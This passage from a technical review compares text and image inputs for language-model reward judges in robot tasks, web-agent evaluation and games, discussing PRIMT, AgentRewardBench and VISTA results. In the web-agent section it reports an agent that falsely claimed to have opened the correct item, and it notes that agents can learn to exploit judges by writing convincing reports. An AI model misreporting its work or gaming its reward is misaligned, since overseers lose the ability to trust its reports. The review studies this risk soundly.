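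In one paper's test, a real robot was supposed to put a piece of fruit in a bowl but kept grabbing a toy ice cream cone. It succeeded 10% of the time at first. The paper's method gave no reward for the cone, and the robot reached 100% after about 90 minutes of training. TOPReward, which uses a vision-language model's probability that the instruction has been carried out as the reward, gave high rewards for both objects, and the success rate fell to 5%.

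This method needs only an instruction for each new task, but the final score again depends on a written description. When Memmel and colleagues left out the list of objects, the scores became less accurate because the descriptions sometimes failed to mention or identify the object that mattered. They also acknowledge that precise distances are hard to put into words. A sentence such as "The gripper lowers the cup to the shelf" could describe a cup standing on the shelf or one still a centimetre above it.

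## Text and images compared on the same tasks

Text and images can both mislead a reward provider, so a designer who can use either needs to know which leads to fewer mistakes. An ideal test would show one model the same episodes as text and as images, then train an agent on each set of judgements with everything else unchanged. For robots, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) come closest to this test in *PRIMT*, although they mainly aimed to show that a system using both inputs beats systems that use one.

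### Eight robot tasks

All eight tasks are simulated. In one, a one-legged robot has to stay upright, and in another, a two-legged robot has to walk. In the other six, a robot arm has to press a button, open a door, sweep an object into a target area, pick up a household object, stack cubes or insert a peg into a hole. Every method that used a language model used GPT-4o, and each result is an average of five training runs.

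The methods differ in where the preference labels come from:

- In RL-SaLLM-F, the model compares lists of numbers from the two trajectories.
- In PrefCLM, the model reads the environment's code and writes scoring functions.
- In RL-VLM-F, the model compares images.
- In PrefMul, the model receives the numbers and the images in one prompt.
- In PRIMT, the model judges the numbers and the images separately, and a program combines the answers.
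- In PrefGT, the labels come from the benchmark's own reward function, which should be an upper limit.

RL-SaLLM-F and RL-VLM-F used the same prompt and the same numbers or images as PRIMT. The images are the first and last frames, plus keyframes where the robot nearly stops, moves abruptly or starts a new phase of the task.

PRIMT did better than the methods that used only one kind of input, and came close to PrefGT. The table gives its advantage in final performance. The last column is a rough calculation from the other two.

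| Simulator | PRIMT over RL-VLM-F (images) | PRIMT over RL-SaLLM-F (text) | Implied advantage of text over images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaWorld | 95% | 32% | 48% |
| ManiSkill | 117% | 109% | 4% |
| DeepMind Control | 68% | 19% | 41% |

Text appears to do clearly better than images in two of the three simulators, but the methods differ in two other ways. RL-SaLLM-F also trains on improved trajectories that the language model writes. RL-VLM-F's reward model takes images as input, while RL-SaLLM-F's takes the simulator's numbers, which are probably easier to learn from. Either difference could explain much of the gap.

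### Where each judge went wrong

Wang, Zhao and colleagues describe four pairs of attempts at opening the door. GPT-4o judged two of them better from the numbers:

- Both robots fail, and the door looks the same at the end. From the images, GPT-4o could not choose. From the coordinates, it preferred the robot that moved steadily towards the handle.
- Both robots open the door, but one hesitates and drifts back slightly on the way. The frames look alike, while the coordinates show the hesitation. GPT-4o used them to pick the smoother attempt.

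It judged the other two better from the images:

- One gripper makes contact at the handle, and the other touches the hinge side of the door. GPT-4o noticed this in the images, but rated the two attempts as equal from the coordinates.
- Only one robot opens the door. From the coordinates, GPT-4o concluded that both had succeeded.

The numbers given to GPT-4o probably contained enough information to avoid the last two errors, which Wang, Zhao and colleagues blame on the lack of direct visual input. They include the positions of the gripper and the door handle, so a gripper on the hinge side should be noticeably far from the handle, and the handle of a door that stayed shut should hardly have moved. A program that printed "The handle moved 0 centimetres" would probably have prevented the last error. GPT-4o seems to have misread a long list of numbers, much as other models miscounted goal positions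 in lists of grid coordinates.

The hesitation is a different case because still frames do not show how long a pause lasted unless each has a timestamp. Whether this matters depends on the goal. The task as described was only to open a door, so a user who does not care about smooth movement could reasonably call that pair a tie.

These examples were hand-picked, so they do not show how often each error occurs. The researchers also tested GPT-4o on 200 pairs of trajectories from the button-pressing task, which human experts had labeled. GPT-4o was generally more accurate with images when the two trajectories looked more different, and with numbers when their movements differed more. The researchers sorted the pairs into 20 groups averaging about ten pairs each, so one wrong label could change a group's accuracy by about 10 percentage points.

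### How PRIMT weighs the two judges

PRIMT asks GPT-4o for several judgements from each input, changing the order of the trajectories at random, and takes a majority vote for each input. It then calculates a confidence for each vote:

$$C = \alpha\,\bar{C} + (1-\alpha)\,v$$

Here C̄ is the average confidence reported in the answers that agree with the majority, v is the share of answers that agree, and α is typically 0.5. If four of five answers favour trajectory A, with an average confidence of 0.9, then C is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.85.

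If the two votes agree and at least one has high confidence, PRIMT uses the shared label. If both have low confidence, it records the pair as undecided. If they conflict, it also considers how easy the pair should be for each judge:

- For images, it turns the keyframes into CLIP vectors and measures the distance between the two sets.
- For numbers, it compares how jerky the movements are. It measures this by the average size of x_{t+1} − 2x_t + x_{t−1}, where x_t contains the state and action at step t. This is zero when every number changes at a constant rate.

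PRIMT scales both results to between 0 and 1. It then uses probabilistic soft logic, a method in which statements can be partly true, to combine them with the confidences. If two statements have truth values p and q, the statement that both are true has the value max(0, p + q − 1).

Suppose the image vote favours A with a confidence of 0.85, and the visual difference is 0.9. The number vote favours B with a confidence of 0.9, but the difference in movement is 0.6. The support for A is 0.85 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.75, and the support for B is 0.9 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.5. The final values must add up to 1, so PRIMT computes the values that fall short of this support as little as possible. With equal weights and squared penalties, A gets 0.625 and B gets 0.375, so the label is A. A rule that used only the more confident vote would have chosen B.

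The movement measure can fail to distinguish a robot that opens a door from one that misses the handle, because both can move equally smoothly. PRIMT may therefore give the number vote little weight on such a pair, even though the handle's position would show which robot succeeded. The distance between the objects' final positions might be a better measure for such tasks.

### How much the second input contributes

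PrefMul performed poorly, even though its prompt contained both the numbers and the keyframes. Wang, Zhao and colleagues suggest that so much unprocessed information overwhelmed the model. They did not test this explanation, and PRIMT has two other components that could account for some of the gap:

1. Before training, a language model writes programs that produce 200 varied attempts at the task. These give the judge something better than random movement to compare early in training.
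2. During training, the language model makes small changes to preferred trajectories to make them worse, for example by adding a hesitation before a grasp. An extra term in the loss pushes the rewards apart at the changed steps and keeps them equal elsewhere.

The researchers tested PRIMT with parts removed on two tasks, opening a door and picking up a household object. Performance dropped sharply when they replaced the soft logic with the rule that trusts the more confident judge, and removing the repeated votes also hurt. These results are good evidence that how a system combines conflicting labels matters. Removing the programs that generate attempts slowed learning but left final performance about the same, while removing the edited trajectories made final performance much worse.

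The edited trajectories also greatly affected the reward itself. The table compares learned rewards with the benchmark's reward on five tasks using R², which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for a prediction no better than always giving the average, and negative for a worse one.

| Task | PRIMT | PRIMT without edited trajectories | RL-VLM-F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Picking up an object | 0.84 | 0.34 | −0.05 |
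| Stacking cubes | 0.78 | −2.28 | −1.50 |
| Pressing a button | 0.87 | 0.53 | −0.61 |
| Opening a door | 0.64 | 0.15 | −4.72 |

Without the edited trajectories, PRIMT matched the true reward less well than RL-VLM-F on peg insertion and cube stacking. All the reduced versions of PRIMT still used both numbers and images. The researchers did not test a version with only one of them, which would have shown how much the second input adds. Their results are therefore much stronger evidence for the complete system than for the value of a second input.

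In *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) also trained agents on preference labels from both kinds of input. The agents performed well in text environments and in one with images. This shows that either input can work, but it doesn't establish which is better, because the researchers used Llama 3 for text and PaliGemma for images.

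### Judging web agents

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) provides a more controlled comparison, using 1,302 attempts by agents to complete website tasks such as shopping or updating a work schedule. Experts labelled each attempt as a success or failure. Four models then judged the attempts from the agent's actions and reasoning and the final web page, which they received either as a screenshot or as an accessibility tree, a structured list of the page's elements that software such as screen readers uses.

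In the table, precision is the percentage of approved attempts that succeeded, and recall is the percentage of successes that the judge approved.

| Judge | Precision, text | Precision, screenshot | Recall, text | Recall, screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8 | 69.4 | 81.6 | 76.3 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 68.1 | 83.1 | 80.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.5 | 64.5 | 86.1 | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3 | 64.5 | 89.8 | 86.1 |

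All four judges recognised more successes from text than from images, while precision hardly changed except for GPT-4o mini. Since false positives usually do more harm in training than missed successes, these results give little reason to prefer either input. With both inputs, at least 30% of the attempts that each judge approved were failures.

The differences are small partly because the judges relied heavily on the agent's own account. GPT-4o mini had a precision of 60.7 and a recall of 73.9 even without seeing the final page. In one case, an agent had to open the item in the second row and second column. It opened one from the first row but wrote that it had picked the right one, and the judge accepted this claim. An agent trained on such judgements could learn to write convincing reports instead of doing the task, so designers should consider leaving the agent's reasoning out of the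 prompt.

GPT-4o mini's precision was 62.1 with both inputs, below the 64.5 it reached with the screenshot alone. This resembles PrefMul's poor result, though the drop is small.

Lù and colleagues also tested two versions of an older type of judge, both using GPT-4o. One received the final screenshot, and the other received a caption that a model had written from it. Overall precision was 67.6 with the screenshot and 67.7 with the caption, and recall was also nearly the same. On a set of tasks that require visual details, precision was 61.2 with the screenshot and 56.0 with the caption, but on a set of complex office tasks it was 59.3 with the screenshot and 66.7 with the caption. A description written by a model can therefore work about as well as the image on average, but it is more likely to lose something when the goal depends on appearance.

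### Playing games from text or images

Several benchmarks test how well the same model plays a game from text and from images, but not how well it rewards another agent. Playing also requires planning and exploration, and a player that misreads one screen can often correct itself on the next. A model that supplies rewards only has to judge what happened, but the agent being trained can learn to exploit the model's mistakes. The benchmarks are therefore useful mainly as evidence of how well models extract information from each format.

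Early results favoured text. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) tested models with a written description of each state, then with both the description and an image. In BabyAI, a set of simple grid puzzles, adding the image lowered GPT-4o's score from 77.6 to 62.0 out of 100, raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 68.0 to 82.0, and left Gemini 1.5 Pro's at 58.4.

BALROG's overall averages for text and images aren't directly comparable, because the text average includes TextWorld, a game with no images. Gemini scored zero on TextWorld because Google's interface kept flagging the prompts as unsafe. Its overall average was 21.0 with text and 25.8 with images, but without TextWorld the text average would be about 25.2, if all the games count equally.

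*Orak* (2025) separates out the video games whose screenshots show everything in the text. Models did much worse on these games with only the image, so they had trouble reading the screen rather than lacking information. In *VS-Bench* (2025), reasoning models made only slightly better decisions from text than from images in a board game, a card game and a video game.

Two 2026 papers found similar difficulties in models released before that year. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* reports that Qwen3-VL-32B, an open-weight model, solved about 10% of a set of puzzles from text, but only 2.8% when the researchers added pictures of the puzzles. *VisGym* tested models on tasks such as mazes and sliding blocks, where a written message told them if they had hit a wall or made an illegal move. Every model's average performance dropped without these messages, although the images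 still showed what had happened.

The strongest recent models do much better with images. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small visual games whose rules the player has to discover. The official test setup presents each screen as a 64 by 64 grid of numbers, and the model scored 13.3 out of 100. When the researchers replaced the grids with images in the same setup, it scored 47.3.

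They then built a better setup, in which the model could look back at old frames, zoom in and request exact pixel colours. With images, the model scored 99.0 with these tools and 70.1 without them. With text grids in the same setup, it did about as well as with images but needed slightly more actions, so the software around the model mattered more than the format.

Two results from the same paper show that vision still causes problems. The score fell to 84.1 when Han and colleagues rendered the games in 3D. In a separate test of solving mazes and tracing tangled lines in still pictures, the model answered 41.0% of the questions correctly without the tools and 63.2% with them.

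### Choosing an input in late 2026

The results for models from 2024 and 2025 are not a good reason to avoid images with a current frontier model, because they depended heavily on how badly those older models read a screen. *VISTA* suggests that this weakness has largely disappeared for simple, clean graphics. It may persist in small open-weight models, which designers often choose because reward systems need so many judgements. Recent models also still struggle with robot videos, where they missed most of the moments when a robot undid its own progress. PRIMT's comparison used only GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so its ranking of the methods may not hold for newer models.

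A stronger model cannot make up for missing information, which makes some choices fairly clear:

- **Exact variables are available.** Text is usually the better choice, particularly if a program first calculates the facts that matter, such as how far the door handle moved. This mostly applies in simulators. PRIMT's number judge also needs these variables. Its agents lifted a block in 7 of 10 trials on a real robot and stacked blocks in 6 of 10, but they had trained in simulation.
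- **Success is visible in a frame.** Images are better when nobody can measure the relevant objects. The system should also let the model zoom in on small details.
- **Timing matters.** A goal such as holding a cup still for three seconds needs measurements over time, or frames labelled with their times.
- **The material is deformable.** Images are the natural choice for cloth, rope or liquid, as Wang, Sun and colleagues argue. However, none of PRIMT's eight tasks involves these materials, so it does not test their argument against text.

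Cost depends more on the amount of detail than on the format. In Han and colleagues' tests, an image took about 308 tokens and a text grid about 4,000. At five tokens per number, such an image takes as many tokens as about 60 numbers. The seven numbers in the cup example would take far fewer tokens than an image, while the 192 coordinates of the folded cloth would take about three times as many. In the PRIMT experiments on MetaWorld tasks, the text-based RL-SaLLM-F cost about $83, the image-based RL-VLM-F about $84, and PRIMT about $120. Switching PRIMT to GPT-4o mini cut its cost by 94% and its performance by 16% to 26%.

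If the budget allows both inputs, judging the text and the image separately is safer than combining them in one large prompt. A designer can keep the labels the two judges agree on and have a person check some of the conflicts. Both judges can still be wrong in the same way if the goal is vague. A current model may handle a combined prompt better than GPT-4o did. In *VISTA*, exact pixel colours raised the score from 94.1 to 99.0, perhaps partly because the model could request them only when it needed them.

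None of these experiments trains agents with a current frontier model while changing only the judge's input. A designer can run a smaller test before training. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) pairs screenshots of Sokoban with text generated from the same recorded boards, and the same approach would work for a reward provider. A few hundred pairs of saved states, each with a person's label, would show which input leads to fewer errors on the designer's task. The pairs should include near misses, such as the hovering cup.
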